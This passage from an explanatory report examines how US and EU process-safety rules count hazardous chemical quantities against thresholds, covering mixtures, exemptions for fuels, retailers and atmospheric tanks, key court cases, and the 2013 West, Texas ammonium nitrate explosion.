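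When a toxic mixture does count, EPA includes only the weight of the listed substance. For example, 20,000 pounds of a mixture containing 10% acrolein counts as 2,000 pounds of acrolein, which is below the 5,000-pound threshold.

A flammable mixture counts either in full or not at all. If it contains at least 1% of a listed flammable substance and itself meets the flashpoint and boiling-point criteria for listing, its whole weight counts. A tank holding 12,000 pounds of such a mixture exceeds the 10,000-pound threshold even if only 2% of the mixture is a listed substance. If the operator can show that the mixture does not meet the criteria, none of it counts. EPA justified treating flammable and toxic mixtures differently by arguing that tests on a flammable mixture show that the mixture itself is dangerous, whereas it did not know whether a mixture containing a toxic substance would meet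 its toxicity criterion.

OSHA at first took a much narrower approach. In a letter to a Missouri state official, OSHA (1992) explained that the quantities in Appendix A applied only to pure or "chemical grade" substances unless the appendix gave a concentration. Under this policy, a large tank of a strong but impure chemical could be outside the standard, even though it might release almost as much vapour as the pure product. The letter is evidence only of OSHA's early policy, because the agency issued a new memorandum on concentrations in 2016.

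Under Seveso, a mixture counts like a pure substance if it stays within the concentration limits in European labelling law. In its answer on methanol solutions, the expert group explains that a mixture stops counting as the pure substance once it no longer has the same hazard classifications. Until then, the operator counts the mixture's whole weight, including any water, because the group allows net weights only for explosives and fireworks. Diluting a chemical can therefore increase the quantity that counts until the mixture is weak enough to lose its classification.

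### When splitting a stock is legitimate

OSHA expected some companies to divide their stocks. The 1992 preamble to its standard suggested that small businesses could disperse their storage around a site so that a release in one area would not cause a release in another. It also suggested smaller, more frequent deliveries, which also reduce the total held. Dispersal is a lawful response to the standard because it reduces the largest possible accident, which the threshold is meant to limit.

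Dispersing chlorine from one large tank into ten small stores may make a minor leak more likely, because the stores have more valves and connections. If each store is below the threshold, the company also no longer has to apply the PSM standard to any of them. Dispersal is probably still an improvement where one large release could have killed many people, but the benefit depends on the stores being independent of one another.

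A company is avoiding the threshold if it divides its stock only on paper and one accident could still involve all of it. The difficult cases involve tanks on either side of a fence, or equipment connected by pipes to a covered process. Two disputes over the PSM standard show how hard it can be to decide where a process ends.

### Motiva and the fence

Motiva Enterprises owned a propane refinery and an adjoining distribution terminal in Delaware City, separated by a wire fence and run by different divisions of the company. The refinery had seven propane tanks, each holding up to 100,000 pounds. Pipes carried the propane over the fence to the terminal, where customers filled their tanker trucks. About 39,000 pounds could flow into a truck in half an hour, but the pipes to the terminal could not hold 10,000 pounds at any one time.

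Motiva accepted that the PSM standard covered the refinery but denied that it covered the terminal. OSHA cited the company in November 2002, and an administrative law judge upheld the citations. Motiva then appealed to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent body that rules on disputed OSHA citations. OSHRC overturned the judge's decision in September 2006, in *Secretary of Labor v. Motiva Enterprises, LLC*.

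The commission agreed that the activity involved more than 10,000 pounds, because each refinery tank normally held that much. But the standard covers flammable substances only if they are "on site in one location", and OSHA had not explained what this phrase added to the definition of a process. There was also no evidence of exactly how far the tanks were from the terminal, or whether a release at one could involve the other. The commission did not decide whether the refinery and terminal were separate operations, so the case is not a precedent for splitting a process between two company divisions.

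OSHA did not explain the phrase until June 2007, when it said the phrase meant neighbouring areas controlled by one employer or a group of affiliated employers. Within those areas, companies must add together the contents of vessels that are interconnected or close enough to be involved in the same release. They can leave out trucks and pipelines beyond the site boundary. OSHA admitted that its reading overlapped with the definition of a process, but argued that some redundancy was unavoidable.

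Under this interpretation, the standard would probably cover a terminal like Motiva's, because that terminal was next to the refinery, had the same owner and was connected to the tanks. The reference to affiliated employers also makes it harder for a company to avoid the threshold by putting each tank in a different subsidiary. EPA's rule has a similar safeguard, because its definition of a site includes neighbouring properties under common control.

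### Wynnewood and the connected boiler

In September 2012, a boiler exploded at the Wynnewood refinery in Oklahoma after too much natural gas entered its firebox, killing two employees. Neither side in the case claimed that the boiler contained a highly hazardous chemical, but it was connected to two units that did. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Tenth Circuit Upholds OSHA Interpretations on Scope of PSM Standard*, pipes carried steam from the boiler to one of these units, a catalytic cracking unit, and carried refinery gas back to the boiler.

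OSHRC held that a vessel can be part of a process through either interconnection or location, and that the boiler qualified on both grounds. The company appealed, arguing that a vessel without a hazardous chemical cannot be part of a process, and that a connection should matter only if the vessel creates a risk of a catastrophic release.

In *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining* (2020), the Tenth Circuit rejected the first argument because the definition covers "any activity involving" a highly hazardous chemical and does not require every vessel to contain one. The majority considered the text clear and refused to look beyond it, but a dissenting judge found the definition's second sentence unclear on this point and thought the court should also consider OSHA's preamble. Safety+Health's *Process safety management* reported that the court upheld the violations because the boiler was an interconnected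 part of a covered process.

The boiler added nothing to the quantity of hazardous chemicals, so the case was about which equipment had to comply rather than whether the refinery exceeded a threshold. But the same definition determines which tanks' contents a company adds together. If a connection alone is enough, two tanks joined by a pipe are one process even if no plausible accident could empty both. That reading goes further than OSHA's original reasoning, which was based on how much a plant could release at once.

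OSHA and EPA define a process identically but may apply the definition differently. In 1994, some commenters objected to EPA that indirectly connected vessels can be unlikely to release their contents together. EPA replied that vessels were interconnected if they had a physical connection that could lead to a release from all of them at once. Two connected tanks could therefore be a single process for OSHA and separate processes for EPA. A company that wants to keep each tank below OSHA's threshold would be wise to remove the pipes between them as well as move them apart.

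## Exemptions for fuels, retailers and atmospheric tanks

In the United States, a site can hold many times the threshold quantity of a dangerous substance and still be exempt from OSHA's PSM standard, EPA's RMP rule or both. EPA exempts flammable fuels that a site burns itself or sells at retail. OSHA exempts retailers, hydrocarbon fuels for a workplace's own use, and flammable liquids in atmospheric (unpressurised) tanks.

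### EPA's first decisions on fuels

In January 1993, EPA proposed to exempt flammable substances that a site used solely as its own fuel. When it issued the final list a year later, it postponed the decision and asked for more comments, seeking evidence that a flammable substance is less hazardous as a fuel than in other uses. EPA later told the Senate that nobody had supplied any. The agency also found records of fuel accidents that had caused deaths, injuries and large evacuations. In June 1996 it decided against the exemption. It told the senators that propane is the same substance whether a site burns it or uses it as a raw material.

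This was consistent with EPA's view that thresholds should depend on a chemical's properties and that local circumstances should affect only the duties. But EPA soon made an exception for gasoline. Gasoline contains listed substances such as butane and pentane, so an operator might have had to count a whole tank of it or prove that the mixture was not volatile enough to qualify. EPA proposed an amendment in April 1996, and that June EPA (1996) suspended the affected provisions so that companies would not have to prepare for duties it might withdraw. The final amendment, in January 1998, let operators ignore the listed substances in gasoline used as fuel and in crude oil and other natural hydrocarbon mixtures before processing.

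Propane users got no such relief, and anyone with more than 10,000 pounds (about 2,400 gallons) in a process had to file a plan by 21 June 1999. The National Propane Gas Association (NPGA) had sued EPA in August 1996.

EPA had also underestimated how many small businesses the rule would cover. It had expected no more than about 300 farms but later estimated 5,300, according to its May 1999 notice. Restaurants and hotels also exceeded the threshold, many of them in rural areas where natural gas was unavailable or too expensive.

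In March 1999, EPA was still defending its position to the Senate. It cited reports of more than 1,000 propane accidents between 1987 and 1998, which had caused 32 deaths and 259 injuries, and a 1984 accident at a propane terminal in Mexico City that had killed 650 people. These figures show that propane is dangerous, but not that a farm's heating tank seriously threatens its neighbours. The Mexico City terminal had several large tanks, and the average release in the American reports was a little over 5,000 pounds, about half the threshold. EPA expected compliance to cost a small user only about $500, but it also told the Senate that it was reconsidering whether a 10,000-pound release generally put the public at serious risk.

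### The 67,000-pound proposal

On 27 April 1999, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., granted NPGA's request to suspend the RMP rule for propane while the lawsuit continued. A month later, EPA (1999) announced its own temporary suspension, which also covered users of other hydrocarbon fuels such as butane and methane. It also proposed a permanent exemption for processes that held no more than 67,000 pounds (about 30 tonnes) of these fuels, or about 16,000 gallons in the case of propane.

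EPA now argued that using a substance as fuel makes an accident less likely. A heating system may consist of little more than a tank, some pipes, a burner and a thermostat. A supplier typically fills the tank once a month or less, so there are few opportunities for a hose or valve to fail. All fifty states had also adopted the National Fire Protection Association's code for liquefied petroleum gas, or something substantially equivalent. EPA thought that these factors together justified an exemption, although none was enough on its own.

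The proposed exemption did not apply to a process that manufactured the fuel, contained another listed substance above its threshold, or was connected to or close to another covered process. For example, a propane tank feeding a burner in a chemical reactor could cause a toxic release if it exploded, so EPA intended to keep it under the rule. The 67,000-pound limit was also meant to exclude retailers and distributors from the exemption, since they handle fuel much more often than a farm does.

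The proposal contradicted EPA's reasoning in 1994, when the agency refused to adjust thresholds for handling conditions or safety standards. EPA now used both to help justify a limit 6.7 times as high. The potential harm would have increased by less than that. By the cube-root rule for blasts, a given overpressure reaches about 1.9 times as far with 6.7 times as much fuel, if the same fraction of the fuel explodes. The added distance could still matter to people living near a tank. EPA relied on its accident data, which showed that small fuel releases sometimes injured workers but usually did little harm outside the site.

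### What the 1999 Act exempts

The U.S. Congress was considering the same problem and chose a broader exemption, out of concern for the burden on businesses that OSHA's standard had never covered. Its *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which President Clinton signed on 5 August, also limited public access to sites' worst-case accident analyses.

Under the Act, the fact that a substance can burn or explode is not enough for EPA to list it when a site burns it as fuel or when a retail facility stocks it to sell as fuel. EPA may still list a fuel if a fire or explosion would cause acute health effects through exposure to the substance or its combustion products, rather than through heat or impact. A site is a retail facility if it meets either of two tests:

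- more than half of its income comes from direct sales to end users
- more than half of the fuel it sells, by volume, goes through a cylinder exchange programme, in which customers swap empty gas cylinders for full ones, often outside a hardware or convenience store

In the rule implementing the Act, EPA (2000) concluded that none of the substances on its flammables list met the health exception. It withdrew its own proposal, which was narrower in most respects.

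| | Court's suspension, April 1999 | EPA's proposal, May 1999 | Act of August 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels | Propane | Listed flammable hydrocarbons | Any substance on the flammables list |
| Maximum quantity | None | 67,000 pounds in a process | None |
| Users | All | Only if the process met EPA's conditions | All |
| Sellers | All | Only those within the limit | Retailers only |

EPA applied the Act by exempting listed substances when they are used as fuel, while keeping them on its list. It identified 19 listed substances that companies had used as fuel, including propane, hydrogen and methane, and could not delete them because all are also raw materials for making other chemicals. For example, 50,000 pounds of propane is exempt if a factory burns it for heat but covered if the factory turns it into another chemical. Fuel held by a wholesaler is also covered.

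The Act does not affect chemicals on EPA's toxic list, even flammable ones such as hydrogen sulphide and ethylene oxide. It also did not change the wording of the general duty clause. EPA had said in its May proposal that users of exempt fuels would still have a general duty to understand the hazards and operate safely.

The income test can give different results for two equally dangerous sites. Suppose two propane depots each hold 500,000 pounds in identical tanks, but one earns 51% of its income from households and other end users and the other earns 49%. Only the first is exempt, unless the second qualifies through cylinder exchange. If the first depot wins a large contract to supply other dealers, it could come under the RMP rule without storing any more propane.

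Industry representatives argued that the rules should never have grouped fuels such as propane and butane with toxic chemicals, according to EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules* (1999). NPGA still took this view in its *DHS CFATS Reauthorization Issue Brief* (2023), where it called propane "a community commodity" rather than a chemical. It was objecting to a separate federal programme for protecting chemical sites from attack, which had a propane threshold of 60,000 pounds and did not exempt retailers.

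There is a fairly strong case for exempting small users, because their equipment is simple and state fire codes already apply to most of it. Setting no upper limit on the exempt quantity is much harder to justify. EPA still believed that large stocks of fuel needed a detailed accident-prevention programme, and concern for farms and restaurants is not a reason to exempt a retailer with several hundred thousand pounds.

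### How many sites left

EPA never published a count of the sites that the Act removed from the RMP rule. It had estimated that the rule covered 69,485 sites and that the agency's own 67,000-pound exemption would reduce this by 19,185, to 50,300. The Act also exempted larger fuel users and most retailers, so if those estimates were right, it probably removed more than 19,000 sites.

The plans that companies had filed are a poor guide to how many sites were exempt. By March 2000, EPA had received about 1,966 plans that listed at least one of the 19 common fuels. But the court had suspended the rule for propane before the filing deadline, so many propane sites had probably never filed. The plans also did not show whether a company burned the fuel, sold it at retail or used it for something else. EPA planned to write to all 1,966 sites and ask them to work out whether they were exempt. About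 200 of them had also reported a toxic chemical, so the rule would still apply to them.

The RMP rule now covers about 11,500 sites, less than a quarter of the 50,300 that EPA expected to remain covered under its proposal. The Act probably explains much of the difference. EPA may also have overestimated the original number, and some companies may have reduced their stocks.

### OSHA's exemptions for fuel and retailers

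Congress modelled the 1999 Act partly on OSHA's exemptions. The PSM standard does not apply to hydrocarbon fuels that a workplace uses solely as fuel, such as propane for heating, unless they are part of a process that contains another highly hazardous chemical covered by the standard. The Act's exemption has no such condition and also covers fuels that are not hydrocarbons, such as hydrogen.

The PSM standard also exempts retail facilities but does not define them. According to EHS Daily Advisor, OSHA explained in the preamble to the 1992 standard that retailers generally sell chemicals in small packages and containers, and gave gas stations as an example. Under this reasoning, the exemption is similar to the rule that quantities in separate processes are not added together. A shop may have a large stock, but it is unlikely to release all of it at once if the stock is in hundreds of small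 containers.

OSHA's enforcement guidance used a different test, which Congress later copied. A business was a retail facility if more than half of its income came from direct sales to end users. The test did not depend on the size of the containers. A farm supplier with a large tank of anhydrous ammonia could qualify because its customers were farmers who used the ammonia as fertiliser.

Such a supplier is still subject to the RMP rule if it has more than 10,000 pounds of ammonia in a process, because ammonia is on EPA's toxic list and the fuel exemption does not apply. A farmer who buys the ammonia and holds it as a nutrient is exempt from the RMP rule under a separate provision.

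### The 2015 memorandum and the court ruling

The retail exemption became controversial after an explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas killed 15 people in April 2013. The company had qualified as a retailer. The White House then ordered federal agencies to review their chemical safety rules. On 22 July 2015, OSHA announced a narrower exemption in a memorandum. It dropped the income test and limited the exemption to businesses listed as retail trade in the government's industrial classification. *OSHA Revises Exemption for "Retail Facilities" from Its Process Safety Management Standard* (Wolff, 2015) describes the change as a revised interpretation of the existing text.

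The law firm Quarles & Brady estimated in *Recent OSHA PSM Decision Places the EPA's RMP Rule on Shaky Ground* that this would have affected about 4,800 sites. Gallagher & Kennedy's *Ruling Prevents Adverse Economic Impact on Farmers and Consumers* (2016) refers to more than 3,800 agricultural retailers. The second figure may be lower because it counts only agricultural businesses.

The Agricultural Retailers Association and the Fertilizer Institute, two trade groups, challenged the memorandum in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. OSHA must give notice and invite public comments before it issues or changes a standard, but not before it explains how it interprets one. The court therefore mainly had to decide whether the memorandum was a new standard.

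In September 2016 a unanimous panel ruled against OSHA and cancelled the memorandum. According to Justia's summary of *Agricultural Retailers Assoc. v. Dept. of Labor* (2016), an OSHA action is a standard if it corrects a particular hazard, but not if it only adjusts how OSHA detects violations and enforces its rules. The memorandum was a standard because it imposed safety duties on previously exempt businesses to address the danger of a chemical release, and OSHA had not followed the procedure required for issuing one.

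OSHA asked the court to reconsider, but the judges refused in December 2016. Safety+Health's *Court denies OSHA petitions to revisit ruling on PSM retail exemption* reported the Agricultural Retailers Association's claim that the ruling would save retailers more than $100 million. That is about $21,000 for each of 4,800 sites. The estimate comes from one of the parties, but it suggests why the industry fought the change so hard. It does not account for the harm that the additional duties might have prevented.

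The court ruled on procedure and did not find that selling ammonia to farmers is less dangerous than selling it to dealers. OSHA can still narrow the exemption through full rulemaking. The decision also affected EPA, which had relied on OSHA's narrower definition when it proposed changes to the RMP rule in March 2016. According to Quarles & Brady, EPA had expected the same 4,800 sites to move to a stricter set of RMP duties.

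### Flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks

Atmospheric tanks, such as the large cylindrical tanks at fuel depots, store liquid at roughly the pressure of the surrounding air. The PSM standard exempts flammable liquids "stored in atmospheric tanks or transferred" if they stay below their normal boiling point without chilling or refrigeration. The exemption has no quantity limit, so it can cover millions of pounds of flammable liquid.

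When a tank of pressurized propane leaks, the propane boils violently and can quickly form a large explosive cloud. A liquid stored below its boiling point usually collects in a pool and evaporates more slowly, which is a reason to treat it differently. The American Petroleum Institute based its objection to the 10,000-pound threshold on this difference.

OSHA read the exemption narrowly at first. In a January 1993 letter, it explained that a tank lost its exemption if it was connected to a process. For example, if a company had 8,000 pounds of alcohol in its mixing vessels and 60,000 pounds in a connected storage tank, OSHA would have counted all 68,000 pounds and applied the standard. If the tank had been exempt, only the 8,000 pounds in the vessels would have counted, which was below the threshold.

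### The Meer decision

OSHA's interpretation failed in a case against the Meer Corporation, which made plant extracts for food and medicines in North Bergen, New Jersey. Meer stored more than 10,000 pounds of methanol and ethanol in atmospheric tanks. OSHA cited it in January 1995 for many violations of the PSM standard, arguing that the tanks were connected to the vessels where Meer mixed its products.

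OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Meer Corporation* shows how weak the evidence was. One inspector testified that fixed pipes carried the alcohol to the production equipment. Another said workers attached a rubber hose when they needed to fill a vessel. Neither knew the manufacturing process in detail, and Meer's plant plans showed pipes between storage tanks but none from the tanks to the production equipment.

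The administrative law judge, Richard DeBenedetto, found that OSHA had not proved a connection. One of OSHA's own officials had testified that the contents of a storage tank would not count if workers carried the liquid to the process in a drum. DeBenedetto saw no logical difference between a drum and a temporary hose.

The judge acknowledged that this was enough to decide the case, but he also considered whether the standard gave companies fair warning. The definition of a process includes storage and movement on site, and the exemption covers liquids that are stored or transferred. The condition that a connection to other equipment cancels the exemption appears in neither provision. OSHA had added it in its letters and guidelines. The judge concluded that the text was too vague to give Meer notice that it had to comply. He cancelled all the PSM citations and upheld only an unrelated one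 about unguarded machinery, with a $1,000 penalty.

OSHA did not appeal. In a May 1997 memorandum, *Coverage of Stored Flammables Under the Process Safety Management Standard*, Miles (1997) told regional offices that the decision rested on "problems in the text of the standard itself". Until OSHA amended the standard, inspectors were not to count flammable liquids in connected atmospheric tanks towards the 10,000 pounds. They could still cite a company if the rest of the process exceeded the threshold or the tank did not meet the conditions of the exemption.

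In Meer, the judge found no proof that the tanks were connected to a process, and his broader criticism of the standard was not necessary to the result. Summaries of the decision nevertheless usually say that liquids in atmospheric tanks do not count toward the threshold even if the tanks are connected to a process. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, describes it this way, as did OSHA. The decision has had such a large effect mainly because OSHA chose to follow it everywhere.

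It also fits awkwardly with the later Wynnewood case, under which a boiler that contains no hazardous chemical can be part of a covered process because pipes connect it to one. A connected tank full of alcohol does not count towards the threshold, although it is plainly the greater fire hazard, because the tank has an exemption and the boiler had none.

### Why EPA refused a similar exemption

Several commenters asked EPA to copy OSHA's exemption for atmospheric tanks. EPA refused in 1994 because its flammables list contained only gases and very volatile liquids, which it considered hazardous however they were stored. OSHA's broader flammables category includes many liquids that EPA had never listed.

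EPA's refusal therefore had limited effect. It matters for a liquid such as pentane, which boils at about 36°C and which a company can keep in an atmospheric tank in mild weather, but not for methanol, which boils at about 65°C and is not on EPA's list. The following table shows how the exemptions apply to a single holding of 50,000 pounds, five times the threshold for flammables under both rules.

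| Holding of 50,000 pounds | PSM standard | RMP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Propane for heating a factory | Exempt as workplace fuel | Exempt as fuel |
| Propane as a raw material | Covered | Covered |
| Pentane as a raw material, in an atmospheric tank | Exempt | Covered |
| Methanol in an atmospheric tank | Exempt | Not listed |
| Gasoline in an atmospheric tank at a fuel terminal | Exempt | Exempt |
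| Anhydrous ammonia at a supplier that sells mainly to farmers | Exempt as retail | Covered |

Gasoline terminals are probably the most important gap. They hold far more than 50,000 pounds, and neither rule normally covers their tanks.

### Three tank fires

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, after the equipment that measured and limited the fuel level failed. The petrol broke into droplets as it fell down the side of the tank, and its lighter components evaporated quickly. The resulting cloud exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday morning and the surrounding offices were almost empty.

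This is strong evidence against the assumption behind OSHA's exemption, because petrol evaporates quickly when it falls from the top of a tall tank, even if it may evaporate slowly in a pool. However, Buncefield was already an upper-tier Seveso site, so bringing a depot under a major-accident law does not guarantee that its safety equipment will work. Seveso has no comparable exemption for atmospheric tanks, and its qualifying quantities for petroleum products are 2,500 tonnes for the lower tier and 25,000 tonnes for the upper tier.

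A similar accident occurred on 23 October 2009 at the Caribbean Petroleum Corporation (CAPECO) terminal near San Juan, Puerto Rico. Gasoline overflowed from a tank while a ship was unloading, and the vapour cloud exploded and set fire to other tanks. The storage tanks were outside both rules because OSHA exempted atmospheric tanks and EPA exempted gasoline, although the terminal held thousands of times the 10,000-pound threshold. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, recommended stronger federal rules for such terminals, including better protection against overfilling.

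The fire at the Intercontinental Terminals Company in Deer Park, Texas, began on 17 March 2019, when a mixture of naphtha (a light petroleum liquid) and butane leaked from equipment connected to a storage tank and ignited. It spread to neighbouring tanks and burned for about three days. Butane is on EPA's list, but the mixture as a whole did not meet the agency's flammability criteria, so it did not count towards the RMP threshold. The tank was also exempt from the PSM standard.

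The main damage at Deer Park came from a long fire, whereas in the other two accidents it came from an exploding cloud. Deer Park therefore supports OSHA's original answer to the American Petroleum Institute, that a liquid can endanger people by burning even if little of it vaporises at once. In its final report, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA remove the exemption for atmospheric tanks and that EPA extend the RMP rule to gasoline and other liquids with the fire association's second-highest flammability rating.

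The case for removing OSHA's exemption is good, at least for large tanks. The PSM standard requires companies to analyse hazards and maintain equipment, and both duties are relevant to a failed level gauge or a leaking pump. We cannot know whether these duties would have prevented the fires at CAPECO or Deer Park. None of the three accidents killed anyone, so the main benefit might be less damage and disruption. A regulator could also set a higher threshold for these tanks instead of applying the 10,000-pound figure to every tank of solvent.

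### OSHA's stalled revision

OSHA would have to amend the standard to correct the wording problem that Meer exposed. In the same 1997 memorandum, Miles said he had asked OSHA's standards staff to consider an amendment. The agency intended to cover tanks that were connected to a covered process or close enough to be involved in a release from one. Years later it was still considering a change, according to OSHA text reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA clarifies the flammable atmospheric storage tank PSM exemption*.

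The project is still among OSHA's "long-term actions", according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda*. *New Regulatory Agenda Updates OSHA Standards Action* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the White House issued the latest agenda on 3 July 2026. A proposal is therefore unlikely before July 2027, thirty years after the agency first told its inspectors that the text needed correcting.

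EPA is closer to changing its rule. Its February 2026 proposal would amend the definition of a retail facility, among other things, and Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reported that the agency expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. But EPA cannot restore coverage of exempt fuels by changing a definition, because the Act itself exempts them.

For atmospheric tanks, OSHA inspectors can still use the alternatives Miles described in 1997: the agency's older standard on flammable liquids, or the general duty clause if they can document a serious risk to workers. Miles expected companies to challenge most such citations and required inspectors to consult the Labor Department's lawyers before issuing one.

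## Ammonium nitrate and the 2013 explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, about 30 US tons (27 tonnes) of ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. Neither OSHA's PSM list nor EPA's RMP list included ammonium nitrate, so no amount of it could bring the depot under either rule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) recommended that EPA add the chemical to its list and that OSHA consider doing the same. An older OSHA rule with a very low threshold did cover the stock, but it had rarely been enforced. Seveso lists ammonium nitrate, but its thresholds are so high that it would probably not have covered the depot.

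### The fire and the explosion

The West Fertilizer Company blended fertilisers and sold them to local farmers. It had 40 to 60 tons of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate in its main building and another 100 tons in a railcar it had not yet unloaded. The building, which dated from 1961, had a wooden frame and no automatic sprinklers. The ammonium nitrate lay loose in plywood bins, and the main bin stood next to a room full of seed, twine and bagged fertiliser.

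At about 7:29 pm, people reported smoke. Volunteer firefighters arrived within minutes, but the hydrant they used was about 1,600 feet away and their hose was 700 feet too short. The fire chief and his assistant were considering a full evacuation, although neither believed the ammonium nitrate would explode. It exploded at about 7:51 pm. In Occupational Health & Safety's *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes* (2016), the lead investigator, Johnnie Banks, said that training and reference materials had not adequately warned firefighters that ammonium nitrate could detonate in a fire.

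The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, two from a nearby apartment building and one from a nursing home. It injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site. More than half of these buildings had to be demolished, including an intermediate school, a high school and the 145-bed nursing home. Insurance-related losses were about $230 million, but the company had only $1 million of cover.

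The toll could have been much higher. The intermediate and high schools had 665 pupils between them, but classes had ended for the day. The blast overturned the railcar without detonating its contents. The depot also had 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia in two pressurised tanks, about 150 feet from where the fire began. One valve leaked after the explosion, but neither tank ruptured.

Pure ammonium nitrate is difficult to detonate, but the Chemical Safety Board concluded that the burning wooden bins had probably contaminated this stock, which made it more sensitive and increased the energy it could release. The board said the detonation could have started at the top of the pile, in the fertiliser against a heated outer wall, or in the pit of the elevator that filled the bins.

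When the board published its report in January 2016, law enforcement agencies were still considering faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart, and arson as possible causes of the fire. In May 2016 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. Critics objected that the bureau had reached this conclusion mainly by eliminating other causes, which is weaker than direct evidence of arson. The cause matters for criminal liability but has little bearing on thresholds, because a wooden building full of ammonium nitrate is dangerous however a fire in it starts.

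### The rule that did apply

OSHA's 1971 standard on explosives and blasting agents has a section on storing ammonium nitrate, including the fertiliser grade. The section applies to any site with more than 1,000 pounds. The main building at West contained 80,000 to 120,000 pounds, at least 80 times the threshold.

OSHA's section on ammonium nitrate requires adequate ventilation and either a fire-resistant wall or a separate building to keep the chemical away from combustible materials. After the explosion, OSHA issued 24 citations to the company, nine of them for serious violations of this section. The company agreed to pay penalties without admitting guilt. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985, when it found problems with ammonia, respirators and record-keeping. The Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that OSHA had ever cited the company over ammonium nitrate before the explosion.

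Few other fertiliser depots had faced enforcement either. The board found 19 inspections elsewhere that had led to citations under the section since 1974, about half of them at explosives companies and other non-farm businesses. It found no such inspections between 1999 and the explosion at West.

One reason may be that the rule is hard to find, since a fertiliser seller has little reason to look in a standard called "Explosives and Blasting Agents". In 1997 a lawyer for the Fertilizer Institute told EPA that the standard applied to a site with ammonium nitrate only if the site also handled explosives. The Chemical Safety Board says this is wrong, because the text plainly covers the fertiliser grade. Safety consultants who visited the West depot after its owners bought it in 2004 did not mention the rule in their reports.

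Federal antiterrorism rules for chemical sites also required the company to report its ammonium nitrate to the Department of Homeland Security. The board put the stock at about 60 times the 2,000-pound reporting threshold. The company had never reported it, so the department did not know it existed. Inspectors can easily check whether a site has crossed a threshold, but they usually depend on the company to realise that it has.

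### Why the PSM and RMP rules did not apply

Ammonium nitrate had a reactivity rating of 3, high enough for OSHA's PSM list, but OSHA left it out. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s and gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

The depot held 34,000 pounds of ammonia, more than three times the PSM threshold, but the company qualified for the retail exemption because it sold mainly to farmers. If the PSM standard had applied, the company would have had to study how the parts of its site could affect one another. The Chemical Safety Board thought this would probably have drawn attention to how close the ammonia tanks were to the ammonium nitrate.

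The RMP rule did cover the ammonia, so the company had to review the hazards of its tanks and file a plan. Its 2011 plan identified toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards. It did not mention fire or explosion, although the tanks stood close to a wooden building.

The ammonium nitrate fit on neither EPA's toxic list nor its flammables list, because it is a solid that helps other materials burn. EPA once had a third category, explosives, but that category probably would not have covered the depot either.

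### EPA's listing and delisting of explosives

In 1994, EPA set a threshold of 5,000 pounds for explosives. The category included only substances that the Department of Transportation's hazardous materials table placed in Division 1.1, which is for explosives where almost the whole load explodes at once. Transport law normally classes ammonium nitrate fertiliser as an oxidiser, not an explosive.

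More than 100 commenters objected to the listing. They argued that other agencies already regulated them, and that the industry's existing safety distances protected the public better because they were based on a lower blast pressure than the 3.0 psi behind EPA's threshold. They also said the threshold would cover far more than the manufacturers EPA had in mind. A blaster may use a little high explosive to set off a large charge of a less sensitive material, and transport law then treats the whole charge as high explosive.

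EPA accepted the second point and did not count mixtures that a company intended to detonate on site. It still listed explosives because it thought that emergency services needed hazard assessments and closer contact with the companies, and because existing rules left the public uninformed about dangers outside the site.

The Institute of Makers of Explosives, a trade association, challenged the listing in court. In EPA's *Settlement Agreement* (1996), the agency undertook to propose removing explosives from the list. In return, the institute's members promised to:

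- post signs at their sites telling people never to fight explosive fires
- notify local planners, fire departments and police when they set up explosives storage at a temporary job site
- write emergency plans for permanent sites with at least 5,000 pounds, if no other law already required one, and give them to local responders

EPA proposed the removal in April 1996 and completed it in January 1998. According to EPA's *Are explosives listed regulated substances under CAA 112(r)?*, the agency concluded that existing regulations and the industry's current and planned practices would promote safety. The decision reversed its 1994 refusal to accept other regulations as a reason to keep a substance off the list.

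A private agreement thus kept the 5,000-pound threshold. It gave local responders much of the information EPA had wanted them to have, but it did not require a worst-case analysis or a plan filed with EPA. Its duties applied only to the institute's members, and non-members received a letter describing those duties.

The delisting did not cause the regulatory gap at West, because the original category had not included ordinary fertiliser. But the firefighters there needed much the same warning that the industry puts on its signs. The Chemical Safety Board advises responders not to fight an ammonium nitrate fire that has grown beyond its earliest stage.

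### Would Seveso have covered the depot?

The table below compares the depot's stock with Seveso's four classes of ammonium nitrate and with the two American thresholds that applied. The building contained 36 to 54 tonnes, and the railcar brought the total to between 127 and 145 tonnes.

| Rule or class | Threshold (tonnes) | Stock at West |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA storage rule | 0.45 | Above |
| Antiterrorism reporting | 0.9 | Above |
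| Seveso, off-specification material or fertiliser that fails the detonation test | 10 | Above, if in this class |
| Seveso, technical grade | 350 | Below |
| Seveso, fertiliser grade | 1,250 | Below |
| Seveso, compound fertiliser capable of self-sustaining decomposition | 5,000 | Below |

Straight ammonium nitrate fertiliser that passes the detonation test has a lower-tier threshold of 1,250 tonnes. Even with the railcar included, the depot held less than 12% of that amount. The summation rule would not have changed the result. The depot's 15.4 tonnes of ammonia were 31% of the lower-tier quantity for ammonia, which counts in the same physical-hazard sum as ammonium nitrate because it is slightly flammable. The two fractions add up to about 0.42, well below the threshold of 1.

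The depot would have come under Seveso only if enough of its stock belonged in the 10-tonne class. This is possible, because workers used the same conveyor for every fertiliser without cleaning it between products, and employees said that some mixing occurred. If mixing had made the ammonium nitrate in the building off-specification, the site would have been in the lower tier, or in the upper tier if the building held more than 50 tonnes. But the operator would have had to recognise the contamination and classify the stock accordingly. It did not know about OSHA's storage rule, so it might well have treated the stock as ordinary fertiliser.

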